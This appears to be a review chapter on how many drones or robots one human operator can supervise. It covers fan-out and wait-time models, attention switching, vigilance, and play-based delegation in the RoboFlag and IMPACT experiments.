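*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the super-active version produced the best results on several measures but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. These mistakes typically followed a chat message that cancelled a target. Across all versions, operators or their software attacked seven wrong targets in the busier session and one in the calmer session. People with the super-active version had the most time to watch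 and were best at answering questions about the current situation, yet they let the computer fire at targets that headquarters had cancelled. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. But people with the manual version, who fired by hand, also made more of these mistakes than those with the passive and active versions, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. With three people per version and about three cancelled targets each, one careless participant could account for much of the pattern.

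Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One man concentrated on two drones at a time and let the others wait. He missed three targets, and one drone strayed slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to supervise all four. He missed six targets, sent a drone through a threat area, and took nearly five minutes to notice that a drone circling over a target had stopped following its plan. He eventually ordered two drones home, but too late to save much. The first man did better because he cut the number of drones he was supervising before he was forced to.

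### Three kinds of waiting

The drone that circled unnoticed for five minutes has no place in the basic fan-out equation, which assumes that a vehicle gets help as soon as it needs it. Using data from the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles wait for their operator. They distinguish three sources of waiting:

- Interaction wait time passes while the operator is already dealing with the vehicle, working out what is wrong and what to do about it.
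- Queueing wait time passes while the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Wait time from loss of situation awareness passes because the operator has not realised that the vehicle needs help.

If two drones need new routes at the same moment, the first waits while the operator works out its route, and the second waits in the queue for as long as that takes. If the operator then stops working without noticing that a third drone has reached its target and is circling, that drone waits because the operator has lost awareness of what it is doing.

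Interaction wait time is already part of interaction time (IT), so only the queueing and awareness waits enter the extended formula as an additional term, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The robot in the earlier example, which needs 20 seconds of help and then works alone for 100 seconds, has a fan-out of 6 if it never waits. If it also waits 20 seconds in each cycle, its fan-out falls to 100 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can look after three robots instead of six.

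Waiting had an effect of similar size in the experiment. Under the heavier workload, it reduced the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the display. The drop was smallest with the super-active version, in which software fired the weapons automatically. This removed much of the work, but operators still had to notice for themselves when a plan needed changing.

Loss of awareness caused most of the waiting, 63 per cent of it in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Averaged over the experiment, awareness waits came to 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queueing. A faster computer or a better order of work would therefore have recovered only a small part of the lost time. The awareness figure may be too high, however, because the researchers counted the time when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. An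 operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it without touching the mouse would have counted as unaware.

The formula also counts all waiting as time taken from the operator. This is reasonable when the operator sits idle without noticing a problem, because that time is lost. It is too strict when a robot waits in a queue, because the operator is helping another robot. If all 20 seconds of waiting in the example were queueing, each robot would take only 20 seconds of the operator's time in a 140-second cycle, so one operator could supervise seven robots, with five working alone at any moment. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit rather than a forecast of how many vehicles a person can control. Even this limit depends on waits they measured with exactly four drones. Queues would be longer with eight drones and would nearly vanish with two.

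The researchers could not separately measure switching time, the time an operator needs to understand a drone's situation again after working on another. Their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, but not when the operator had understood its problem, so the interaction wait includes the switching time.

### The cheapest number of aircraft

*Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, 2007) presents a model of how many aircraft a commander should assign to one operator, which may differ from the most that person can handle. The model adds up operating costs such as fuel, the cost of missed targets and the cost of delays that arise when the operator is slow. The best number of aircraft is the one with the lowest total cost.

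Suppose that each aircraft costs 10 units to send and each missed target costs 30. A fourth aircraft that prevents one miss is worth sending, because it adds 10 to the total cost but avoids 30. If the operator is already stretched and a fifth aircraft prevents no more misses, it only adds 10. A sixth that distracts the operator into missing a target adds 40, which is 10 for the aircraft and 30 for the miss. The best team has four aircraft, even though the operator could have coped with five.

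The researchers searched for the lowest cost using simulated annealing, in which a computer makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. They compared a theoretically perfect operator with one who had realistic delays from slow decisions, poor communication and mental load. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the best number for the realistic operator was between two and four aircraft, and performance fell off significantly beyond about five. The lowest-cost team was therefore one to three aircraft smaller than the largest team the operator could handle.

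The right number of aircraft per operator depends on the cost of the aircraft and the harm done by missed targets and delays. If missing a target would be disastrous and aircraft are cheap, a commander may accept an overloaded operator to hit one more target. If each aircraft is expensive and a delay does little harm, two may be enough. An experiment can't determine how much weight each of these factors deserves. The model's advantage is that anyone who uses it to choose the number must state those weights.

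### Predicting teams that nobody has tested

Each of these estimates came from people supervising a particular number of vehicles. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether measurements with one team size can predict the results with another. Twelve people, ten of them students, worked with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They used the robots to fetch objects from a maze, in an early version of the task that Crandall used again in the 2011 study of operators' choices. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a given city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a video.

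Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, but no more with eight. People with six or eight robots also lost more of them than people with two or four. Teams of four to six robots had the best overall results, but as in the cost model, this range depends on the relative value of robots and objects. Here, losing one robot cancelled out collecting one object. If robots had been worth much more than objects, a smaller team would have had the best result.

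The comparison also showed why fan-out is hard to predict. Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams, but neglect time rose sharply with team size. People with two robots had time to change a robot's route before it had finished, and often did, while people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Robots in larger teams therefore appeared able to manage longer without attention, although all the robots were identical.

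The researchers tried four existing methods of predicting fan-out, each from data on a single team size:

- Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood had done, gave an answer that rose with the number of robots people had. It was reasonable, at about four, only when the data came from teams of eight.
- The basic formula had the same problem. Its estimates fell into the correct range of four to six only with data from teams of six or eight.
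- The formula with wait times gave similar answers whichever team the data came from, but they were too low.
- The performance curves that Crandall had developed at Brigham Young University gave three robots from most of the data and five from teams of six.

None of the methods reliably produced estimates in the range of four to six. The estimates that included wait times were steadier because waiting increased along with neglect time, and the two largely cancelled out. These estimates may have been too low because, as the robot example suggests, the formula counts the time robots spend in a queue as time the operator is busy.

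Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation of the whole team. It combined four measurements: how a robot performs while someone attends to it, how it performs while nobody does, which robot the operator chooses next, and how long that choice takes. The simulation used the full spread of each measurement rather than the average, so it could reproduce moments when several robots needed help at once. The researchers ran it 10,000 times for each prediction.

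This simulation's predictions followed the actual trend in both objects collected and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic. They became less accurate as the difference in size between the tested and untested teams grew. Data from teams of two robots were a poor basis for predicting teams of eight, because operators with eight robots choose and neglect them differently. Predicting a new team's performance therefore required knowing how operators divide their attention at that team size, as well as measurements of the robots and the controls.

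In a later study with 64 participants, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) tested a different kind of prediction. They built a model from data on one version of the task and used it to predict results with other controls and more autonomous vehicles. The predictions were reasonably good. This kind of prediction may be more useful to designers, since it helps them decide whether a new display or a better autopilot is worth building before recruiting people to test it.

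### From students and simulators to real missions

Only the Tomahawk experiment used a sizeable group of military personnel. The estimates for aircraft rest largely on 12 people with at most two hours of training, and those from the maze experiments on students and other volunteers. Professionals might handle more vehicles because routine parts of the work take them less time. Porat and colleagues, who worked with experienced operators, concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones, but only to monitor the drones' health. This higher number doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because the task was also easier.

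The strike simulation ran about four times faster than real time, to fit a mission of several hours into 30 minutes. This may have made the task harder than a real mission, because drones reached their next target four times sooner while operators needed just as long to think as usual. If the robot in the example had come from such a simulation, its 100 seconds of neglect time would be 400 seconds in reality. With 20 seconds of interaction and no waiting, its fan-out would then be 21 instead of 6. But the faster pace also removed the long, uneventful stretches in which operators get bored, and a real shift lasts much longer than half an hour.

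Real vehicles would also have problems that the simulations left out, such as the position errors that spoiled waypoint commands at Brigham Young University. Crandall and Cummings give this kind of problem as a reason their numbers do not carry over to real robots. In both the strike and the maze experiments, all the vehicles were of the same type and worked independently, so the results do not cover teams with a shared plan, or mixed fleets, whose operators have to remember what each type can do.

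## Attention switching, situation awareness and boredom in laboratory studies

In the MIT strike simulation, drones waited mainly because their operators had not noticed that the drones needed help, even though the operators were doing nothing else at the time. Other researchers have tried to explain such lapses by studying how people divide their attention, some starting with a single aircraft.

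### One aircraft, three tasks

Around 2002 the US Army used two people to fly each of its reconnaissance drones and hoped that one person could eventually fly two drones. In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) of the University of Illinois first tested how well one person could fly one drone. Eighteen student pilots flew three simulated missions of about an hour each. Each mission had ten legs, and at the end of each one the pilot circled a building, zoomed in and reported which tanks or helicopters stood on which side of it. On the way, the pilot had to spot a camouflaged bunker in the camera picture and inspect it in the same way. The pilot also had to watch four gauges and had about 30 seconds to report any that drifted into the red.

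The tasks interfered with each other. Pilots strayed from the route, so only 72 per cent of the bunkers appeared in the picture, and pilots found about two thirds of those. When a gauge failed just before a bunker came into view, detection dropped from 50 to 17 per cent, and the bunker was usually out of view by the time the pilot had dealt with the gauge.

Wickens and Dixon tested two ways of helping the pilot in a simulation. In the first, a voice read out the instructions and an alarm sounded when a gauge failed. In the second, an autopilot flew to coordinates that the pilot typed in.

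The sounds helped pilots notice failures sooner and more often while they were flying, but made no difference while they were inspecting a target. Keeping the target in view, counting vehicles and working out which side faced north took so much thought that pilots did not respond to the alarm. Wickens and Dixon call this cognitive tunnelling, which means staying with one task for so long that the others suffer. When an inspection and a gauge report overlapped, pilots with the sounds or the autopilot took five to six seconds longer to finish both than the two tasks took separately.

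With the autopilot, pilots found 90 per cent of the bunkers that appeared in the picture. Manual steering had required regular looks at the map, even though there was no wind and the pilot only twisted a stick to turn. The autopilot also had an unfair advantage because the bunkers lay exactly along its route, but counting only visible bunkers removes most of it. However, this autopilot never failed, so pilots did not have to check it.

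### Adding a second aircraft

In the follow-up, *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had each pilot do the same job once with one aircraft and once with two, and showed each aircraft on its own screen. They assigned 12 of the 36 pilots to each of the three versions and offered small cash prizes for the best results.

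| Version | Aircraft | Bunkers found | Gauge failures noticed | Time to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | 57% | 85% | 7.2 s |
| No help | 2 | 40% | 73% | 10.9 s |
| Sound | 1 | 45% | 92% | 3.6 s |
| Sound | 2 | 28% | 98% | 3.9 s |
| Autopilot | 1 | 92% | 93% | 8.3 s |
| Autopilot | 2 | 79% | 83% | 11.2 s |

Adding a second aircraft barely affected steering or reports on the main targets. Pilots treated these tasks as their main job and searched less well for bunkers. An evaluation that measured only whether the aircraft reached their targets would have suggested that one person could fly two with no loss of performance.

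Sound almost removed the effect of the second aircraft on how well pilots monitored the gauges, but it didn't help them find the bunkers, which they could do only by looking straight at them. The autopilot helped pilots find the bunkers, but its users still took longer to notice a failed gauge when they had two aircraft.

This time, pilots with the sound version answered alarms within a few seconds even during inspections. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to the prizes and suggest that tunnelling is more a strategy than a fixed mental limit. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment could win a prize, so the comparison without prizes relies on different people in an earlier experiment.

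The experiment also tested whether people can work on two tasks at once. If they can't, doing both should take as long as the two separate times added together. If seeing and hearing draw on partly separate mental resources, a sound should let the tasks overlap. In the few cases where a gauge failed on one screen during an inspection on the other, pilots with the sound version finished both jobs in less than the sum of the separate times. Without help, they took longer than the sum. They seem to have lost time going back and forth between the screens, which were so far apart that pilots usually had to turn their heads.

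Wickens and colleagues also found that pilots finished a task faster when a second one arrived sooner on the other screen, and they think pilots sped up under pressure. But they included only tasks that overlapped, which could produce the same pattern even if no pilot hurried. A second task that arrived 60 seconds into the first counted only if the first lasted longer than that, so late arrivals were paired with long first tasks.

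### How often the software should ask

An autopilot takes over one task completely, but software can also share a decision with the operator. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulated search for targets with up to four aircraft. They also varied the reliability of the software's advice. According to Porat and colleagues, operators performed clearly better with management by consent than with either alternative. Ruff and colleagues thought the difficulty with several vehicles was keeping the operator in the loop on all of them, and the requests for approval in management by consent at least draw the operator's attention.

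This advantage may not last as the number of requests grows. In the MIT strike experiment, the display closest to consent produced the worst results under pressure. Porat and colleagues cite a study by Cummings and others in which software offered new plans for a group of vehicles at different rates. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. With four aircraft, an operator may have time to consider each proposal, but Ruff's experiment cannot show how many more aircraft it would take before operators approve proposals without thinking.

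Mixing levels of automation also hurts performance. In another experiment that Porat and colleagues describe, software helped to assign camera tasks to aircraft and then to plan their routes. People did better when both steps had the same level of automation. If the software needs approval for one step but not the other, the operator has to remember which rule applies.

### What happens in a switch

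Suppose an operator is inspecting a building with one drone when another loses its satellite position. To help it, the operator has to go through five steps:

1. Notice the alert. In the experiment with two aircraft, this took about 4 seconds with a sound and 11 without.
2. Leave the first task. The operator puts the first drone into a safe circle, or finishes the inspection while the second drone waits.
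3. Rebuild the second drone's situation, including where it is, where it was going and what is near it.
4. Act, for example by steering the drone into the open.
5. Return to the first drone, find the building again and recall what the report has to cover.

If these steps take 4, 3, 8, 10 and 5 seconds, the operator spends 30 seconds on a problem that needs 10 seconds of action. The other 20 seconds, spent noticing, leaving, rebuilding and returning, are the switching cost. The operator may also make mistakes after returning. Better displays could shorten these four steps, but a faster autopilot would not. In the Illinois simulation, pilots without an autopilot had to look up their destination again after inspecting a bunker and turn the aircraft back towards it. The autopilot did part of the return step for them by resuming the route automatically.

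Squire and Parasuraman measured one effect of switching, the extra time it takes. People supervised four or eight partly autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. They took longer to change to a different action than to repeat one, and changing took longer when the robots were more automated. The number of robots did not affect the extra time needed to switch.

Eight robots are still harder to run than four, even if each switch takes the same time, because the operator has to switch more often. If every robot needs one switch every two minutes and each switch takes 5 seconds, the operator spends 20 seconds of every two minutes switching with four robots and 40 seconds with eight. The effect of automation is harder to explain. Operators may have followed highly automated robots less closely and so needed longer to work out what was happening when they stepped in. If so, automation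 can slow down each intervention even as it reduces how many are needed.

An operator can need full control of a vehicle for much longer than a few seconds. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. They ask how one person could supervise several driverless cars that need a remote driver at every roundabout. The operator has to build up attention before a car reaches the roundabout, and only one of the cars can be in a roundabout at a time. On a route with three roundabouts, two cars can be spaced so that they never need the operator at the same time, but a third is hard to fit in.

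The solution depends on whether a car can wait. If the cars can pull over, software can hold one back until the operator is free. If surrounding traffic can push them closer together, Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the cars have to cross the city one at a time. The operator then gains nothing from having three. This is a calculation, not an experiment with people, but it shows that demands on the operator can coincide even when they are predictable.

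### Choosing when to switch

If switching between vehicles hurts performance, software might help by telling the operator which one to attend to next. In the Carnegie Mellon simulations, a good order of work improved performance greatly, provided the operator followed it. With real people, the gains have been disappointing. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, revisited experiments in which software directed operators to robots using a demonstrably better strategy, but performance did not improve. The researchers had suspected that people switch less well when they can't choose the switch themselves.

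The experiments in *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* support the same conclusion. In one, robots had failures of varying difficulty, and software either directed operators to the quickest repair, directed them to the robot that had waited longest, or gave them an open queue. Operators whom the software directed did worse than predicted. A person who chooses the next robot can start thinking about it before leaving the current one, and an instruction to switch may prevent that preparation. This explanation is tentative, but it gives designers a reason to show operators the waiting vehicles and let them choose when to switch.

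### Long missions with little to do

All these operators had plenty to do. More automation can leave operators with long periods in which nothing needs their attention, and they may then miss something that does. In 2009 the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight flew 150 miles past their destination. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, attributes this to a loss of vigilance, the ability to stay alert over time.

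In Cummings's laboratory at MIT, Hart had people supervise a mixed group of simulated vehicles for several hours. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner did most of the work, and Hart varied how much was left for the operator.

Operators were distracted for most of the mission, and the share of time they spent fully focused on it fell from hour to hour. Those who focused more performed better, especially at tracking. But low workload did not always harm performance. Hart's participants did both better and worse than those in an earlier study at moderate workload. Some of the best performers concentrated intensely throughout, while others stayed engaged by switching their attention from time to time.

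Operators also made extra work for themselves, tending to stay busy for a similar share of the time, well above what was necessary, however little the mission required. Busier operators did better at finding and destroying targets, but the automation did worse at tracking them. A bored operator who keeps giving new orders may pull vehicles away from targets the vehicles were following. This explanation is a guess, because Hart measured only an association.

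The extra work complicates the rule of thumb that performance drops once people are busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. If an operator is busy for half of a shift, some of that activity may just be a way to stay awake that they would drop if real work arrived, in which case they have more spare capacity than their busy time suggests. Adding vehicles could reduce the boredom, but it would also increase the chance that several need help at once, possibly when the operator isn't paying attention.

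### Watching 15 aircraft and directing three

Porat and colleagues found a limit of 15 drones for health monitoring in tests with reserve soldiers who had years of experience with military drones. Separate tests measured how many aircraft a person can direct.

Five operators first compared 13 readings from each of five aircraft with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators were exhausted in less than an hour. The researchers then displayed all the aircraft together on the screen and marked readings that were out of range. Operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, and they did as well with ten aircraft as with five. With a single status icon for each aircraft on the map, and an alert when one left its route, they managed 15 to 17 aircraft.

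The researchers then added graphs of each reading over time, which helped operators find the cause of a fault. Operators found it in under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But the number of aircraft they could look after fell again, to about ten, because they spent more of their time on diagnosis. The limit of 15 applied to operators who noticed that something was wrong but did little about it. The same five people took part each time, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

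Directing aircraft was much harder. Ten operators used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted only four minutes, and its eight events never occurred together. Even so, seven of the ten operators gave up before the end. An operator can check an aircraft's health by glancing at an icon, but has to watch the video, remember what it showed before and decide whether a movement matters.

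The result depended on what the three cameras were looking at. In a later test, single operators watched one building with three aircraft and missed only 3 per cent of the vehicles that entered or left it. Their tools could make a camera revisit a list of points or make one aircraft follow another. Both the task and the tools had changed, so the test cannot separate their effects. With four aircraft, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth video picture.

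Adding people did not remove the difficulty. A team of three with three aircraft missed only 1 per cent of arrivals and departures, but reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operator took three and a half. Each team member knew one picture well and had to learn about the others by talking to teammates. But only the single operator had the special tools, so better tools for teams might narrow the gap.

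Porat and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a ground robot that patrolled a border fence at walking pace or a little faster. When one operator took over both driving and watching, the time to identify a hazard on the fence rose from three seconds to nine, and the share of missed hazards from 2 to 5 per cent. Only three people tried this, but it agrees with the Illinois result that even one vehicle can involve more tasks than one person can comfortably combine.

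### What each added vehicle contributes

An operator who supervises more vehicles gives each one less attention but may still get more done overall. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) reviewed earlier studies and designed a computer model of this trade-off. In their model, each added vehicle increases total output by less than the one before, and eventually the total falls.

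Suppose one drone inspects 100 windows an hour. With two drones, divided attention reduces the output of each to 90, for a total of 180. Three drones inspect 75 each, or 225 in total, and four inspect 50 each, or 200 in total. The third drone adds 45 windows, but the fourth reduces the total by 25 because the operator neglects the other three to look after it. In the Illinois experiment, adding a second aircraft increased the total. Pilots using autopilots found 92 per cent of the bunkers with one aircraft and 79 per cent with two. If each aircraft passed ten bunkers, the number found rose from about 9 to 16.

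The results of a recent experiment with more vehicles seem to follow the same curve. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a display for a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the room. The operator sees a miniature city with the drones moving around its buildings and can zoom in on one drone, change its route or fly it by hand. Six experienced drone pilots used the display to inspect five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones flew themselves, while the pilots launched them after charging, rerouted them and rescued those that lost satellite positioning.

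In seven minutes, each drone covered an average of 39.6 inspection points in a fleet of 5, 38.2 in a fleet of 10 and 32.1 in a fleet of 15. The fleets' totals were about 198, 382 and 482, so going from 5 to 10 drones added 184 points and going from 10 to 15 added 100. The buildings had only 532 points. If each counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 points even with a perfect operator, so part of the decline must come from the drones running out of work, a problem Olsen and Wood had called task saturation.

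Situation awareness is better evidence of strain on the pilots. Xu and colleagues tested it by freezing the simulation three times per session. On a scale from 0 to 1, pilots' knowledge of the drones' condition fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. Average workload rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. They conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while keeping their awareness, but most of the loss occurred between 5 and 10 drones. The study had six pilots and their scores varied widely, so it is uncertain where the drop occurs.

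Knowledge of the mission as a whole fell less, from 0.76 to 0.70. Pilots with larger fleets were even better at naming the buildings where drones were working, perhaps because 15 drones were often spread across all five buildings. But they were worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces. So a pilot could have a fair idea of where the fleet was without knowing what it had achieved or which drones were in trouble.

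The experiment compared fleet sizes but did not test an ordinary screen, so it cannot show whether the miniature city raised the number of drones a pilot could handle. Pilots did change how they worked as the fleet grew. With 5 drones, one pilot rerouted individual drones so that the smaller buildings were finished first. With 15, the same pilot left planning to the software and tried only to keep the drones safe. Another called 5 comfortable and 10 a stretch, and said, "15 I only do in a simulator." Two pilots asked for a way to group the drones by building, so that they could watch and command each group as a unit.

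## Tasking a team by goals and plays: the RoboFlag and IMPACT experiments

In the early 2000s, the human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a general method for commanding several vehicles with a single order, modelled on how people delegate work to each other. Sheridan had compared the operator to a manager who leaves the details to staff. But a manager can also vary how much to leave to them, by giving more instructions for an unusual job or asking a new assistant to show the plan first.

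*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that people rarely have such a flexible relationship with machines. Usually the designer decides in advance what the software does and what the person does, as with the four displays in the MIT strike experiment.

Their alternative, Playbook, takes its name from team sports, where a captain can start a rehearsed move with a word. The operator of several robots calls a play, such as "search this building", sets the details that matter and leaves the rest to planning software. Commanders used similar ready-made orders, called tactics, in OFFSET, a US programme of field exercises with about 100 robots. Calling plays only works if the operator and the software share a vocabulary for tasks, goals and limits. Each order also sets bounds on what the software may decide, and looser bounds save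 the operator more work. For example, an operator may let the software pick any drone except the one guarding the gate, or require it to get approval first.

Engineers call this adaptable automation, because the person decides with each order how much to hand over. In adaptive automation, the software changes how much it does, for example when the operator seems overloaded, and the operator may lose track of who is doing what. Miller and Parasuraman expected flexible delegation to improve situation awareness, even out workload and help people use automation where it suited the task. But *Delegation Interfaces* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) had pointed out that automation can also increase workload and the need for training, reduce awareness, and contribute to accidents when a poor interface coincides with an unlucky combination of events.

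### One play from start to finish

US military researchers built IMPACT, a control station for mixed teams of air, ground and sea vehicles. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps between an order and its execution in IMPACT. The example below follows those steps with invented numbers.

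It is getting dark, and a guard reports someone near a warehouse. The operator clicks on the warehouse on a map and chooses an aerial search of the building from a menu of the plays available there. The operator only has to specify the type of play and the place, but adds that the drone needs an infrared camera and should get there as fast as possible. The software works out which drone to send and what route it should take.

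To do so, it gets estimates from a route planner of how long each drone would take, how much energy it would use and whether it would stay in radio contact. Four drones are within reach:

| Drone | Camera | Time to arrive | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Daylight only | 2 minutes | 10% |
| B | Infrared | 4 minutes | 25% |
| C | Infrared | 6 minutes | 15% |
| D | Infrared | 7 minutes | 30% |

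A can't see in the dark, so the software discards it. D meets the requirements, but B would arrive sooner and use less battery, so there is no reason to send D. Choosing between B and C means trading speed against battery. Engineers call both plans Pareto optimal, meaning no other plan is better in one respect without being worse in another. Because the operator asked for speed, the software ranks B first.

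The operator sees the proposal in a list and as a dashed line on the map, and can accept, change or cancel it. This is management by consent, but the operator approves a whole plan instead of each movement. Once the operator accepts, the software programs the drone's autopilot and points its camera.

Another program monitors the play and alerts the operator if the drone enters a closed zone or is going to be late. Suppose B runs into a headwind and now needs nine minutes. The operator can replace B with C and keep the other settings, without replanning the search. But C has been patrolling a fence, so the operator has to decide whether to leave that stretch unwatched. The software reports when the search is complete.

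If the operator had insisted on an infrared search within three minutes, no plan would have met the requirements. IMPACT informs the operator when this happens. The operator could then send A, which would arrive in time but see little, or wait for B. The software can calculate both arrival times, but the operator has to judge whether an early look is worth more than a clear one.

### Plays against an unpredictable opponent

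In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

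In the first of three experiments, participants did not know whether their opponents would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised participants' success rate and shortened the missions. Unpredictable opponents test delegation well because a plan that suits a defensive opponent may fail against an attacking one, and the operator has to change it quickly.

In the second experiment, operators did better when they could combine plays with manual control. Their subjective workload rose slightly, probably because they had one more thing to decide. Manual control is useful when a play is nearly right but one robot is about to run into trouble. Without it, the operator would have to accept the mistake or stop the play.

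In the third experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared eight interfaces. These differed in how general an order could be, from a waypoint to a complete play, and in whether an order went to one robot or to several. People did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

A likely reason is that choosing how to give an order takes time. Suppose each robot needs a new order every 40 seconds, and giving it takes 5 seconds. If the operator also spends 2 seconds choosing between a play and waypoints, four robots take up 28 of every 40 seconds, but eight would need 56. Without the choice, eight would need exactly 40. Flexible control may also involve more switching between actions, and Squire and Parasuraman found that switching takes longer than repeating the same action.

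The researchers also ran a computer simulation of the operator's work, repeating the task many times with randomly varied durations. The results closely matched the changes in workload that people had reported with the different interfaces. Workload was higher with eight robots than with four, and generally higher when the simulated operator could only set waypoints. But it was relatively low when one waypoint command went to all the robots at once. This suggests that operators save effort mainly by giving fewer orders. Plays are one way to do that, and sending every robot to the same place is another, though it may be a poor way to capture a flag.

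So flexible delegation worked better than more restricted control with four robots, though it took slightly more effort, but it did not work better with eight. This is a problem for the method because operators most need help with large teams. IMPACT's designers tried to reduce the work needed to give each order by having software choose the vehicles and routes.

### Twelve vehicles guarding a base

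The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) led the IMPACT project, which included researchers from three US services. The operator helped defend a simulated military base. The vehicles patrolled by themselves until something happened, such as an unidentified boat approaching, and the operator then had to send one or more of them to deal with it.

*Evaluation of Interface Modality for Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments. In a 20-minute trial of an early version of IMPACT, six people each supervised three aircraft, two ground vehicles and a boat, with 13 plays to choose from. In the main experiment, each person supervised 12 vehicles, four of each kind, and could choose from 25 plays and two types of patrol.

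Eight people with relevant military experience, six of whom had flown drones, took part in the main experiment. After a day of training, each completed four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with a comparison system that represented the state of the art when the project began. With each system, one mission was busier than the other. Operators had to react to alarms, arrange for certain buildings to be photographed from all four sides at regular intervals, send a drone ahead of a ground vehicle, and answer a commander's questions about how soon vehicles could reach a gate.

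The comparison system also had route-planning software, but it had no plays, did not recommend which vehicle to send and did not monitor plans automatically. Operators did better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance. They also needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to task the vehicles, and rated IMPACT easier to use.

The main experiment shows that people with suitable experience could run a mixed team of 12 vehicles for an hour at a time, and that they did it better with plays and the supporting software than with a route planner alone. It can't show how much each part of IMPACT helped, because IMPACT differed from the comparison system in so many ways. Operators may have saved the most time by not having to compare 12 vehicles, or by not having to check whether each one was on schedule. The experiment also doesn't show that 12 is the limit, because it never varied the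 number of vehicles.

The operators called 388 plays in their 16 hours with IMPACT, or about one every two and a half minutes. They could keep up this pace partly because they did not have to interpret the video. Another person, working with the experimenters, acted as a sensor operator and reported by chat and radio what the cameras showed. In the tests by Porat and colleagues, single operators who had to watch the video themselves felt lost with only four aircraft. If we count the sensor operator, IMPACT had six vehicles per person, not 12. Even six may be too many for a real base, where several cameras may show something important at once.

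The researchers later adapted IMPACT so that several operators could share vehicles and pass tasks to each other. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer describe a task list that showed the priority and status of each task and who was responsible for it. An evaluation found that the most important details about the vehicles' tasks had to be easier to reach. A summary saves space, but it doesn't save operators time if they have to open every entry to learn which vehicle is on its way.

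IMPACT's vehicles existed only in simulation, but AFRL had also worked with real aircraft. In 2007 it began a five-year programme on stations from which one operator could control several drones for surveillance and for air support close to ground troops. *Multi-UAV Supervisory Control Interface Technology*, by Patzek, Zimmer and colleagues, describes the programme's repeated rounds of analysis, design, simulation and flight tests. The programme was one of the US demonstrations in the report of HFM-170, a NATO research group on supervising several uncrewed systems. Repeated flight tests are especially important for plays, because the quality of a planner's choice of vehicle depends on the accuracy of its estimates of wind, fuel and radio contact.

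AFRL has since moved towards using a central station on a real base. AFRL (2024) describes Project BOAR, a system designed to control air, land, surface and undersea vehicles from one place for emergency response, building inspections and threat detection. The laboratory developed it with the wing that runs Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and has demonstrated it at Travis Air Force Base in California. As in IMPACT, the vehicles carry out the low-level tasks.

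### When no play fits

The IMPACT missions drew on an earlier study of how people defend bases, and the operators had 25 plays made for that job. For some events, an on-screen task list showed the standard steps, with a button for the matching play. The experiment therefore mainly shows how well plays work in situations that designers have foreseen.

The main objection to plays is that they may leave operators unprepared for situations that no play covers. Suppose a drone crashes on the warehouse roof and starts a fire while the intruder is still inside. The base has a play for searching the building and another for watching an area, but none for guiding firefighters past a possibly armed person. The operator has to improvise, perhaps steering vehicles by hand for the first time in weeks. Because the software chose the vehicles and routes, the operator may also have only a vague idea of where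 they all are. At the pace of the IMPACT missions, an operator who spends ten minutes on the fire comes back to about four other tasks.

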